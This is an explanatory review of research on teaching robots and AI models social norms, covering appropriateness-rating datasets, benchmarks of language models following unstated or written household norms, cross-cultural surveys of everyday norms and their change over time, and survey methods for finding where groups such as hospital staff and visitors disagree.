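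The dataset covers 16 robot actions. Seven chores, such as vacuuming and carrying drinks, each count as two actions, because the robot might do them within a circle around itself or along an arrow on the floor. The other two actions are picking things up and starting a conversation. Fifteen English speakers recruited online rated the actions in each picture from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). They also said whether the picture contained a child or an animal, so that the researchers could spot people who weren't looking at the pictures.

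Raters considered vacuuming and carrying large objects less appropriate when the robot was very close to people. They considered starting a conversation more appropriate close up, and their ratings of it also depended strongly on whether the robot was facing the group. A single personal-space rule would therefore be wrong, because the right distance depends on what the robot is doing.

Tjomsland and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from 29 numbers, including the distances to the three nearest people, the number of children and whether the robot faced a group. The network also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. On 100 pictures not used in training, its average error across the 16 actions was 0.48 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). It was most accurate for picking things up, at 0.19, and least accurate for vacuuming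 along an arrow, at 0.56. When the network learned the actions one after another, as a robot that gains new abilities would, the average error rose to 0.63.

Whether an error of half a point on a five-point scale is small depends on how much the ratings vary. If nearly every picture scores between 3 and 4 for carrying drinks, a program that always answers 3.5 would do well too. The researchers compare three versions of their own network but do not include a baseline this simple. The error is also probably measured against each picture's average rating. In *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026), which uses an extended version of the data, models missed individual people's ratings by about 1.3 points when they considered only the scene, and by about 1.1 when they also considered who was rating.

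The simulator supplied the exact distance to the nearest child, so the network did not have to recognise anything. A real robot would have to estimate that distance from its camera while the child moves. MANNERS-DB therefore tests whether a program can predict what people find appropriate once it has a correct description of the situation. It also includes only one living room, so it cannot show how appropriate behaviour differs in other places where people are arranged the same way.

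### The same people in a different room

Later papers that build on MANNERS-DB have addressed several of these limits. *GRACE* (2024) combines language models with people's explanations of their ratings. It uses an extended dataset, MannersDB+, with 1,000 scenes for each of three robots. (Ozbey's team count 444 annotators, who contributed about 21 annotations each, although *GRACE* describes the 9,238 annotations as 9,238 annotators.) In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (2024), separate learners train on their own shares of the pictures and combine what they have learned. This could suit a group of robots whose owners don't want to share recordings of their homes.

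Both of these still used living rooms. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) added five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. In the paper's example, a crowded room in a home suggests a party, where serving food or starting a conversation is fine, but a crowded room in an office may be a meeting, where both would be disruptive. A network trained only on homes could learn that serving food is fine in any crowded room.

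Karpinski and colleagues make two copies of every picture. One shows the room with the people and animals covered up, and the other shows the people and animals on a blank background. Each copy goes through its own part of the network, and a final part combines the results into a score for each action. The covers' shapes and positions would reveal where everyone stood, so the program adds random covers taken from other pictures of the same place.

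The usual methods for transferring what a program has learned from one place to another try to make it ignore the differences between them. That makes sense for recognising chairs, because the room doesn't change what counts as a chair. But the right behaviour often changes because of the differences between rooms, so a program that ignored them after learning to serve drinks in one room would also serve drinks during a meeting in another.

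The robot in this study encounters the six places one at a time and practises on stored examples from earlier places so that it doesn't forget them. Karpinski and colleagues report that their method beats several existing ones and that the order of the places affects the results. A hospital robot might therefore behave differently depending on which ward it trained on first. However, the scenes are still computer-generated images without motion, so they cannot show whether a meeting is just starting or breaking up.

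### Do current models notice norms that nobody mentions?

Today's large AI models are trained on text about meetings, queues and bedrooms, so they may not need ratings for every arrangement of people. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro apply this knowledge while doing another task. Newer versions of all three models now exist.

Each of the 550 simulated scenes gives the model a first-person picture, an everyday goal and a list of possible actions. The model can reach the goal by either following or breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention. In one task, it has to get to a bin across a road, and a crosswalk is visible. The researchers checked that the goal can be reached in every scene without breaking the norm. They scored only the actions the model chose, so writing that one should use the crosswalk did not raise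 its score.

Without any hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The researchers repeated every scene with a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and again with the specific rule. The models followed the norm in 43.9% of attempts with the reminder and 63.8% with the rule. Results varied widely between tasks.

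| Task | Followed the norm with no hint | With a general reminder | With the specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Returning a shared object after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Crossing the road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Giving way to another person | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
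| Leaving other people's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

Task design may partly explain some of the very low scores. In the private-room task, a friend asks the visitor to help find his ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. Many people would take that as an invitation to fetch it. In the dishes task, the goal is only to eat some bread, and the norm applies once the bread is gone, so a model that stops when it has done what was asked will always fail. The prompt also describes the model as an agent in "AI Town" and doesn't mention other people's comfort, so the models could have treated the scenes as puzzles.

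These objections do not apply to the queue task. Nobody needs to be told not to push in, yet the models waited their turn in fewer than one attempt in ten. Telling them the rule raised this only to about a third, so knowing the norm was not the main difficulty in this task.

### What kind of hint helps

To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help in the same scenes.

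| What Gemini received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from *NORMBANK* | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A general reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

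Describing the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. For the queue, the description was only that several people were already standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. The picture showed these people to Gemini in every version of the test. Gemini had apparently learned the norm already, since the description helped without stating it. It had failed to treat the line as relevant to its plan.

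The descriptions partly reveal the answer, because whoever wrote them knew the norm and therefore knew which facts to mention. The description of the private room even includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. But the model could not reliably pick out the few facts that matter by itself, so the improvement still helps to locate the problem.

A search program picked five general norms from *NORMBANK*, the collection by Ziems's team, based on the task, the location and the visible objects. These barely changed Gemini's compliance, but the result is harder to interpret because the researchers did not check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene. If a robot at a pickup point receives five norms about tipping, the problem is the search, and a short list written by the people who work there might help much more.

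A small model trained for the purpose did better than the search. It was given the picture and the goal, and wrote a sentence or two about what might matter. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes, and its hints more than doubled Gemini's compliance. When the researchers gave the small model only the goal, its hints left Gemini doing both things right in only 15.8% of scenes, worse than with no hint.

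Even with the specific rule, all three models failed at the goal, the norm or both in 49.4% of attempts. A program classified the failures by type. Failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of attempts without a hint to 12.5% with the rule, but cases where the model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

A robot can follow a norm and still fail at its task, as a hospital robot would if it never interrupted anyone and never delivered its message. In one test, the model is lost and should ask for directions from somebody who isn't already in a conversation. When the researchers told the models not to interrupt people, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of attempts that met both the goal and the norm fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

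### Do models follow rules that go against habit?

Staff on a ward can give their robot the local rules, which it then has to read and apply at the right moment. *LUDIUS* tests this in simulated homes, with newer models than those in *NormAct*. One of its six parts has 100 scored episodes about a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The model receives the household's rules in advance. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed between 77% and 87% of the episodes.

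The 11 episodes with reversed rules, such as one in which children are served before elders, test whether the models were reading the rules or relying on custom. Models that passed the original version of an episode also passed the reversed version in 56 of 57 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave an elder an object with both hands or with one, depending on which the rule required. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon failed because it used up its permitted calls by repeatedly searching its memory, not because it followed custom.

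This is good evidence that current models can put a written rule ahead of custom, but it comes from one family's holiday, and the rules were short, explicit and already in the prompt. The simulator also made recognition easier by labelling people's faces with their names and supplying a view in all directions.

Rules can be harder to apply when the situation changes. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. Under a household rule, nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam, but Grandma has said that everyone may now share the food on the ceremony table. The correct response is to give Emma the rice cakes from that table. No model gave Emma the soup in the eight attempts the researchers describe, but four attempts still failed. Kimi K3 withheld the ceremony food despite Grandma's permission, and GPT-6 Astra said "Rice cakes it is" but never went to get them.

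Following the prohibition was easier than keeping track of a permission that somebody had granted since, or carrying out the plan. Testing robots only on what they avoid can therefore be misleading, because a robot that does nothing breaks very few prohibitions.

### Which step is the weak one?

The weakest step for current models is recognising what matters in a situation, which takes more than naming the room. The models in *NormAct* usually saw enough to reach their goals, and Gemini knew most of the norms once somebody described the relevant facts. But the models often missed that an open bedroom door or a line of people called for a different plan.

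*LUDIUS* contains a similar case from an ordinary day. Arthur announces that he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue one. The robot heard earlier that Arthur's towel is grey and that the blue one is for guests. GPT-6 Astra told him this without being asked, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol replied, "All right, Arthur."

Once a robot has worked out which norms apply, it still has to act on them. *LUDIUS* attributes 47% of the leading models' failures across all six parts to aiming at the wrong thing. In the other 53%, the model was trying to do something appropriate but didn't manage it. Action could well be a bigger problem on a real ward, since simulated robots don't drop trays or get stuck on a threshold.

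Retrieval seems to be the smallest of the three problems when norms are common knowledge or written into the instructions. It is still a problem for local norms that nobody has written down, because the robot was never given them.

A survey that only asks nurses "What are you supposed to do here?" collects norms but not the signs nurses use to judge when each one applies. It would help to add a question such as "What should a new colleague look for before walking in?" The answers might include a drawn curtain, a doctor at the bedside or a patient with her eyes closed. Designers could store each norm with its sign ("if the curtain is closed, wait outside") and have the robot check for the signs at the door. Judging by Gemini's results, such a list would help the robot more than a larger collection of general norms.

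## How far do the norms of a setting differ between societies?

A hospital in Stockholm has collected the norms of its wards for a delivery robot, and a hospital in Addis Ababa wants to buy the same robot. The second hospital could survey its staff from scratch or start from the Swedish norms and correct them. The better choice depends on how much norms differ between the two societies.

The largest body of evidence is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, researchers surveyed 25,422 adults in 90 societies. Participants rated 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and flirting, in 10 situations: a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. The rating scale has six points, from −2.5 (extremely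 inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), with no neutral option.

Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, about 33 on average. This gave each society about 54 ratings per combination.

### What societies share

People in different societies put the combinations of behaviour and situation in much the same order. Worldwide, people judged shouting in anger, cursing and arguing the least appropriate of the 15 behaviours, and using a mobile phone, eating and talking the most appropriate. Job interviews and funerals were the strictest situations, and parties and public parks were the most relaxed.

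Kimmo Eriksson, one of the lead researchers, says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) that people all over the world consider it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street. According to IESE Business School, people almost everywhere reject singing in a library, arguing at a funeral and kissing in a job interview. The paper shows each society's ratings as colours in a chart, so a designer who wants the Ethiopian figure for talking on a bus has to look it up in the public data.

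The researchers conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. This is true of the situations they studied, which include some as different as a funeral and a party. But norms could well differ less between similar settings, such as a maternity ward and a surgical ward, than between two countries.

The choice of behaviours also makes agreement between societies more likely. The researchers wanted behaviours that made sense everywhere, and asked their local colleagues to report any that didn't. The list therefore leaves out customs that only some societies have, such as serving elders first at Seollal. It contains no obligatory behaviours either, so the survey can show that people everywhere tolerate talking in a restaurant, but not whether they agree on how to greet a patient or who must leave the room when a doctor arrives.

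### Why some norms vary more than others

The researchers asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem. Participants could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that it had some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. For example, people tended to consider kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies lacking in sense.

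Societies agreed closely on which behaviours are vulgar, which are inconsiderate and which lack sense. When the researchers divided the societies into two halves by their moral values, the answers from the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

Whether people consider something vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour itself. The situation accounts for only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A loud laugh, for example, disturbs people in a library but hardly anyone in a park.

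The more people called a behaviour inconsiderate or senseless in a particular situation, the less appropriate it was rated there, with a correlation of −0.95. This is partly a result of how the question was asked. One of the possible answers was that nobody would disapprove, so the share of people who name a problem almost has to fall as a behaviour becomes more acceptable.

Societies differ mainly in how much weight they give to each concern. In one study, participants faced nine dilemmas, such as choosing between causing someone pain and being disloyal to their own kin. Some answers put individuals first (their freedom and protection from harm), and others put the group first (loyalty, authority and purity). Average scores for individualistic morality, a preference for the first kind of answer, ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

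Societies with a more individualistic morality have more permissive norms overall. Ratings are 0.28 points higher for each additional point on the morality scale, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 points between Sweden and Ethiopia. Differences in morality account for 57% of the variation in societies' overall ratings.

The gap between societies varies by behaviour. Individualistic societies are especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about behaviour that bothers others. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports, for example, that the less a society tolerates talking during a film, the more it tends to tolerate loud laughter in a park. A robot that moved from Stockholm to Addis Ababa could therefore get some norms wrong if it made every norm stricter by the same amount.

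These results remained much the same when the researchers controlled for national income and for the tendency of neighbouring societies, and those with related languages, to be alike. They also held when the researchers excluded the 39% of participants who had failed an attention check. This exclusion was important because the pass rate varied widely between societies, and careless answers pull averages towards the middle, which can make a strict society look lenient.

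### Different norms, or the same norm with different strength?

Two societies can differ in two ways that matter to a robot. Suppose that talking on a bus scores +0.6 in one society and −0.6 in another. The two hold different norms, since most people in one probably accept it and most people in the other probably don't. If singing in a library scores −1.0 in one society and −2.0 in another, both reject it, but one does so more strongly. (All four scores are invented.)

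A rough calculation shows when to expect each kind of difference. In their 2026 comparison of the survey with language models, Eriksson and colleagues report that the models' estimates for different societies had an average standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points, about half the real variation after correcting for sampling noise. The real standard deviation for a typical combination should therefore be a little over half a point. If it is 0.55 and the societies' ratings follow a bell curve, the number of societies that disagree with the worldwide verdict depends on how far the worldwide average is from zero.

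| Distance of the worldwide average from zero | Societies out of 90 expected on the other side of zero |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | Fewer than 1 |

Some combinations vary more than this and others less. In general, though, societies probably differ mostly in how much they disapprove when the worldwide average is strongly negative, and many probably hold opposite norms when it is close to zero.

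A difference in how strongly societies hold a norm still affects what a robot should do. If a robot can make an urgent delivery only by breaking a mild prohibition, it should perhaps break it. Where people hold the same prohibition more strongly, the robot should wait or ask.

IESE Business School describes the variation between societies as a difference in how severely people penalise a behaviour, but the survey asked how appropriate each behaviour was, not what happens to people who do it. The researchers leave open how punishment varies across everyday behaviours. A low rating could go with a scolding in one society and silent disapproval in another, and a robot would find silent disapproval much harder to notice.

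### Who answered the survey

The samples do not represent whole nations. Researchers recruited people by email, through social media and through survey companies. Eriksson and colleagues report that students made up an average of 70% of participants across the societies. Of all participants, 55% said they were students, 23.5% said they were not, and the status of the rest is unknown. The average participant was 27. Most hospital patients are considerably older, and many would probably have been hard to reach through a university mailing list.

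The survey also asked about broader values, and the researchers compared its averages with nationally representative data. The two correlated at 0.73 for views on personal freedom, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God, so the samples seem to reflect how nations differ in their values. But this doesn't show that students and older people agree about everyday norms, such as whether to use a phone in a restaurant. A representative survey of those norms would be a better test.

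The number of ratings per combination also varied, from 1 to 217. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the apparent variation between societies is noise from asking a limited number of people.

A few gaps in the data are probably not random. Because of local ethics rules, the survey left out questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and questions about kissing and flirting in Kuwait. If norms about these behaviours are especially strict where researchers are not allowed to ask about them, the survey understates how much societies differ.

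### Tight and loose nations

The survey took most of its behaviours and all its situations from *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011), a study of 6,823 people in 33 nations. Gelfand and colleagues distinguished tight nations, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, from loose nations, which have weak norms and more tolerance. The idea came from anthropology, where Pelto had classed the Hutterites among the tightest of 21 traditional societies and the !Kung among the loosest.

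Gelfand's team measured tightness with six statements about the participant's own country, including that there are many social norms people are supposed to follow, that others strongly disapprove when somebody acts inappropriately, and that people almost always comply with norms. The first two concern what people demand of each other (injunctive norms) and the third concerns what they do (descriptive norms), so the score combines both. A country with strict rules that people often ignore could get the same score as one with few rules that everyone follows.

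The national averages are very reliable, but they are a poor guide to individuals' answers. Only 13% of the variation in answers was between nations, and the rest was between people in the same nation. With about 207 participants per nation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for an intraclass correlation of 0.13, which is the figure that Gelfand's team report. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that one nation scores as tighter than another, but cannot assume that a particular nurse considers her country tight.

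The team measured situational constraint separately by adapting Price and Bouffard's grid to 12 behaviours in 15 situations. Unlike the tightness statements, these ratings don't require participants to judge their country as a whole, which is difficult for anyone who has lived in only one.

Gelfand and colleagues report that tighter nations tend to have a history of more threats, such as dense population, scarce resources, territorial conflict and disease. These nations also tend to have more autocratic governments, more restricted media and everyday situations that constrain behaviour more. The researchers argue that nations under threat need strong norms to coordinate people's behaviour. This is plausible, but a comparison of nations at one time can't show that the threats came first. Neighbouring nations also share much of their history, so the 33 nations provide fewer than 33 independent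 pieces of evidence.

The later survey points to a different problem, that a single score hides too much. If one nation is stricter than another about talking at the movies but more relaxed about laughing in the park, it makes little sense to ask which is tighter without naming a behaviour. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* presents its findings as a complement to Gelfand's work, not a refutation. It argues that societies with an individualistic morality are looser overall, but that how much looser depends on what is wrong with the behaviour.

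Tightness seems to last. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between scores collected two decades apart in the 26 societies where both teams used the six statements. A correlation this high would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only the public mood at the time or the particular people who took part.

### How norms changed in twenty years

Gelfand's team collected their data between 2000 and 2003, so comparing them with the newer survey also shows how norms have changed. The main comparison covers 12 behaviours in 10 situations across 22 societies. The table gives the average change for the eight behaviours that changed most.

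| Behaviour | Change in average rating | Societies, out of 22, where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Kissing, talking, singing and bargaining changed by less than 0.1 on average.

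Norms have become more permissive, as the paper's title says, but the overall rise was only 0.03 points on a scale that spans five. Headphones, which far more people own now than in 2000, account for a good deal of that rise. In a separate analysis of 26 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that 56% of the combinations that had changed became more acceptable. When they left out headphones, the share was 51%, so about as many norms had tightened as had loosened.

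The changes in particular behaviours are more convincing because they went the same way in so many societies. As the researchers expected, people became stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The researchers also expected more tolerance of vulgar behaviour, but the model showed less. Perhaps people now object to vulgarity because it offends others, even if they mind it less themselves. The paper gives flirting and cursing as examples of this stricter attitude, but its table shows that cursing became slightly more acceptable.

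Some of the change may not be real, because the two surveys had different respondents and the researchers adjusted only for age and gender. Two surveys also can't show whether a norm changed gradually or all at once.

### What can travel with a robot

The Swedish list would be a reasonable starting point in Addis Ababa. Strong prohibitions on disturbing people are the safest norms to keep, since people everywhere seem to object to similar behaviour for similar reasons. It would help to store each norm with its reason. If the Swedish list says "do not play sounds in the corridor at night" because patients are asleep, the staff in Addis Ababa can quickly tell whether that reason applies to their corridor.

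Even if a norm holds in another society, its strength there needs checking. Anything that people might consider indecent also needs checking, because societies weigh vulgarity differently. In a hospital, this could include a robot entering while a patient is undressing, or a robot with a female voice attending to a man. The survey didn't cover either situation, so the hospital would have to find out how people view each one.

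Borderline norms, with average ratings close to zero, need a new survey, as do obligations and courtesies, which the 90-society survey left out. That survey also dropped the doctor's office, the situation in Gelfand's study that most resembles a ward. Ratings of the Swedish list can't reveal an Ethiopian custom that isn't on it, so it makes sense to have staff list their own norms before they see the Swedish ones.

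A designer who has no local answers could use an older survey from the right country. Over twenty years, the 12 behaviours changed by about 0.2 points on average, up or down. Two societies chosen at random differ by about 0.6 points on a typical combination, if the standard deviation is 0.55. Averaging over situations and societies hides some of the change over time, so this comparison favours the old survey. Even so, twenty-year-old answers from Ethiopia would probably be a better guide to Ethiopian norms than new answers from Sweden.

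Norms about technology are an exception. The rating for headphones rose by almost half a point in twenty years, and the survey of 2000 to 2003 had no question about using a mobile phone. A hospital might repeat its questions about general manners about every ten years, but those about phones, cameras and robots every year or two. It should also update a norm immediately when the rule behind it changes, for example when a ward introduces new visiting hours.

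## What can a robot do when people who share a setting disagree?

In a hypothetical hospital waiting room, 90% of staff and 10% of visitors think it is fine to take a phone call. If a designer surveys 50 people from each group, 45 staff and 5 visitors say yes, which is half of the 100 people. The room seems to have no norm about phone calls, although each group has a clear one. If the designer instead surveyed 40 staff and 10 visitors, 74% would say yes, and the robot would learn that people accept calls even though 90% of visitors object.

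For yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of the answers depends only on the share of yeses, so it can't show whether the disagreement is between groups. If half the answers are yes, it is the same whether two groups disagree or 100 people each toss a coin.

Sometimes the groups seem to disagree because they understand the question differently. Staff who are asked about "phone calls" may think of their own calls, often about patients, while visitors may think of other visitors chatting. Asking each group about each kind of caller could give results like these, which are also invented.

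| Who answers | Calls by staff are fine | Calls by visitors are fine |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90% | 15% |
| Visitors | 85% | 10% |

Here the groups agree almost completely that staff may take calls and visitors may not, so the designer only has to record the caller's role as part of the norm. If visitors also object to calls by staff, then the groups do disagree about the norm.

### How to find a hidden split

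If the designer suspects that particular groups disagree, the simplest method is to compare their answers. Even ten people in each group are enough to detect a gap of 80 percentage points, because the margin of error on that gap is roughly 26 points.

When nobody knows which groups disagree, the designer can sort respondents by their answers. Suppose that on each of ten yes-or-no questions, 90% of staff give one answer and 90% of visitors give the other. Two people from the same group would match on about eight questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%), and two people from different groups on about two (18%). A clustering program looks for sets of people who match each other more often than they match everyone else, so it would find the two groups without data on anyone's job. If each person were undecided instead, any two would match on about five questions.

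Clustering works less well when the groups differ on only a few norms. Suppose two groups are split on 3 of 40 questions, and 90% of all respondents give the same answer to each of the other 37. Two people from the same group would then match on about 33 questions, and two people from different groups on about 31. The eigenvalue check for a shared culture could also miss such a split. Clustering programs will divide almost any set of people if they are set to find two groups, so the designer should check that the division holds with new respondents.

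Ratings can show a split as two peaks, as in the invented example of nurses' ratings of visitors' dogs. A split is harder to interpret when respondents choose between actions. Suppose half say it is best to answer a ringing phone quietly, and half say it is best to go outside. Charness and colleagues point out that this could mean there are two norms, or one norm that allows both actions. To find out which, the designer can ask those who prefer going outside how they feel about people who answer quietly. If they don't mind, the robot can do either.

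### Asking people how many norms they see

Economists have developed ways to ask respondents how opinion is divided. In a method that Dimant used in 2023, which Charness and colleagues describe, people spread ten points over the possible actions to show how likely they think it is that an earlier participant endorsed each one. The bonus in dollars is:

bonus = 0.5 + p − 0.5 × Σpᵢ²

Here p is the share of points on the right answer, and the sum is of the squared shares for all the answers. Suppose the right answer is the one given by a randomly chosen colleague, and a nurse thinks her colleagues are evenly split between two actions. If she puts all ten points on one action, she earns $1 or nothing, an average of $0.50. If she puts five on each, she earns $0.75 either way, so she earns more on average by reporting the split. But a respondent has to place all ten points even if she thinks everyone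 disapproves of both actions, so the answers show only which action is more acceptable.

Schmidt's method avoids this problem by having people spread 100 tokens over ratings from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". They earn €0.20 for each token on the rating that gets the most tokens on average. However, someone who only wants to maximise her expected earnings should put every token on the rating she thinks is most likely to win, so those who spread their tokens may just be more cautious.

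In *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024) let people describe several norms at once. Respondents in their Norm-Drawing Task mark each of several policies as appropriate, inappropriate or neither, and each full set of marks counts as one view. They can draw up to nine views, and then estimate how many people out of 100 hold each.

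Each person's chance of a $1 bonus depends on how much their estimates overlap with the average of everyone else's. The researchers take the smaller of the two numbers for each view and add these up. If a nurse estimates that 60 out of 100 people accept phone calls and 40 reject them, and the others' average is 50 and 50, the overlap is 50 + 40 = 90, which gives her a 90% chance. If she reported that all 100 people held the same view, her chance would be 50%.

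The researchers tested the task on seven political issues with 996 Americans, because they knew that Democrats and Republicans would differ. Some respondents described the views of Americans in general, without any mention of parties. On immigration, the most common view they described resembled the norm that Republicans had reported for their own party in a separate Krupka-Weber task, and the second most common resembled the Democrats' norm. Respondents thought that only 35% of Americans held either of these two views, so they saw much more variety than a split between two parties. Other respondents were asked to guess the single most common opinion among all Americans, and their answers were not very informative, much like the 50% in the waiting room.

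The parties were also divided internally, to different degrees. When Democrats described their own party's views on same-sex relationships and marriage, 95% of them drew the same view as the most common, and on average they thought 76% of the party held it. When Republicans described their party's views on gun violence, only half drew the same view as the most common, and on average they thought 13% of the party held it. A designer who finds that nurses and visitors differ should therefore also check whether the nurses agree with each other.

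The task took about 16 minutes for three issues, compared with 9 for the Krupka-Weber version. It also shows only the divisions that people know about. Americans often hear what the two parties think, but a nurse may not know how visitors feel about phones. For a ward, it seems better to ask each group for its own views and use a task like this to look for divisions the designer hasn't thought of.

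### The same robot on different wards

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the medical wards resisted it, while staff on the post-partum wards, which care for mothers after birth, made it part of their routine.

*A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot's summary of the study, attributes the contrast to working conditions, so the staff of the two wards didn't necessarily have different values. On the post-natal ward, critical situations were rarer and people had fewer tasks to juggle. A maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always there to load the robot with linen. Staff on the cancer ward had a heavier workload and less patience with interruptions, so the same robot was a much greater burden to them.

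If a designer had asked all these people whether the robot may interrupt them, the average answer would probably have suited neither ward. Giving each ward its own rule would solve that problem, because the robot can always identify which ward it is on. Separate rules wouldn't help in the waiting room, where the people who disagree sit next to each other.

People in one workplace can see the same robot differently. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) ran a snack-delivery robot in an office for four months, with each employee using it for two months. Employees gave it various social roles beyond that of a delivery person. Its visits also made them more polite or protective of the robot, and sometimes jealous.

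Neither study counted how many people held each norm. A useful study would survey each group's norms before a robot arrives and then observe whose objections cause trouble.

### Predicting each person's opinion

A robot could learn what each individual thinks instead of looking for groups. Ozbey and colleagues built StARS to do this, using the same approach as services that recommend films. The program takes a few of a person's ratings and predicts the rest, partly from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

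It describes each person, scene and action with a list of numbers, which it learns from the ratings. Simplified to one number each, the prediction is:

rating = (person × scene + scene) × action + offsets

Suppose the number for a scene with a dog close by is 1 and the number for serving food is −1. Anna's number is 0.8 because she worries about food near animals, and Ben's is −0.5. The first part of the formula gives −1.8 for Anna and −0.5 for Ben. If the offsets add up to 4 for both, the program predicts that Anna will rate serving food here at 2.2 and Ben at 3.5. The second "scene" in the brackets is the same for everyone, so the program can make a reasonable guess for people it knows little about.

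The offsets allow for people who rate everything higher or lower than others do. Some of the program's advantage could come from the offsets alone. That part would be of little use to a robot, because if Anna rates everything one point lower than Ben, they still agree on which action is best.

The researchers tested StARS on MannersDB+, the extended set of living-room ratings. Predictions from the best network given only the scene correlated at 0.31 with people's ratings. Adding the rater's identity raised the correlation to 0.57, so the ratings contain a good deal of consistent personal opinion, which averaging would discard. In a second dataset, 12 people rated how robots moved around others. The correlation was already 0.92 without the rater's identity, which left little room for improvement, and adding it raised the correlation only to 0.94.

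The test ratings came from people whose other ratings the program already had, so they don't show that it can predict a stranger's opinions. Most people in a waiting room are strangers to the robot. Even with perfect predictions, the robot would know only that one person will mind when Anna and Ben are in the same room, not what to do about it.

### Personal preference or norm?

A rating of appropriateness can also mix what people would like with what they think is expected of them. A visitor who would like to phone her sister may still agree that she shouldn't do it in the waiting room. She and a visitor who wants quiet would then have different preferences but accept the same norm.

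In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a guest is supposed to wait for the host but would rather start eating while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and, separately, what would be socially appropriate.

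The two answers differed only modestly overall. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow the preference themselves than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing. A designer therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that people are always more lenient with themselves.

People agreed least about situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people notice more variation in a culture they know well and rely on simpler ideas about other cultures. If the same is true of wards, outsiders may agree about a ward's norms only because they don't know the exceptions. Agreement was measured as the share of participants who chose the more popular of two answers. This share tends to be higher in small groups. If five people each chose an answer by tossing a coin, the more popular answer would get an average of 69% of the votes.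 So the comparison is fair only if similar numbers of people judged their own country and other countries.

Language models were poor at predicting where people would disagree. The researchers gave each of six fairly small models different personas, and checked whether a model's answers varied more in the situations that divided people. The highest correlation was 0.24. Some models often chose the majority's answer, but a model can do that without distinguishing a 55% majority from a 95% one.

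### Do models know whom a norm binds?

If staff and visitors have different norms, the robot also has to apply each norm to the right people. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a similar problem with countries. Of its 3,323 norms, 2,348 belong to particular cultures in 49 countries, and the other 975, such as the ban on torture, are supposed to bind everyone. The test looked for three kinds of error: applying a local norm to everybody, treating a universal norm as a local custom, and assigning a local norm to the wrong country.

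The most common error depended on how the researchers asked. When models had to label each norm as universal or specific, they labeled local norms as universal in fewer than 8% of cases, but some often treated universal norms as local. GPT-4.1 did this 70% of the time. When the researchers asked about one country at a time, the models almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but the worst of them linked about a third of the local norms to a wrong country.

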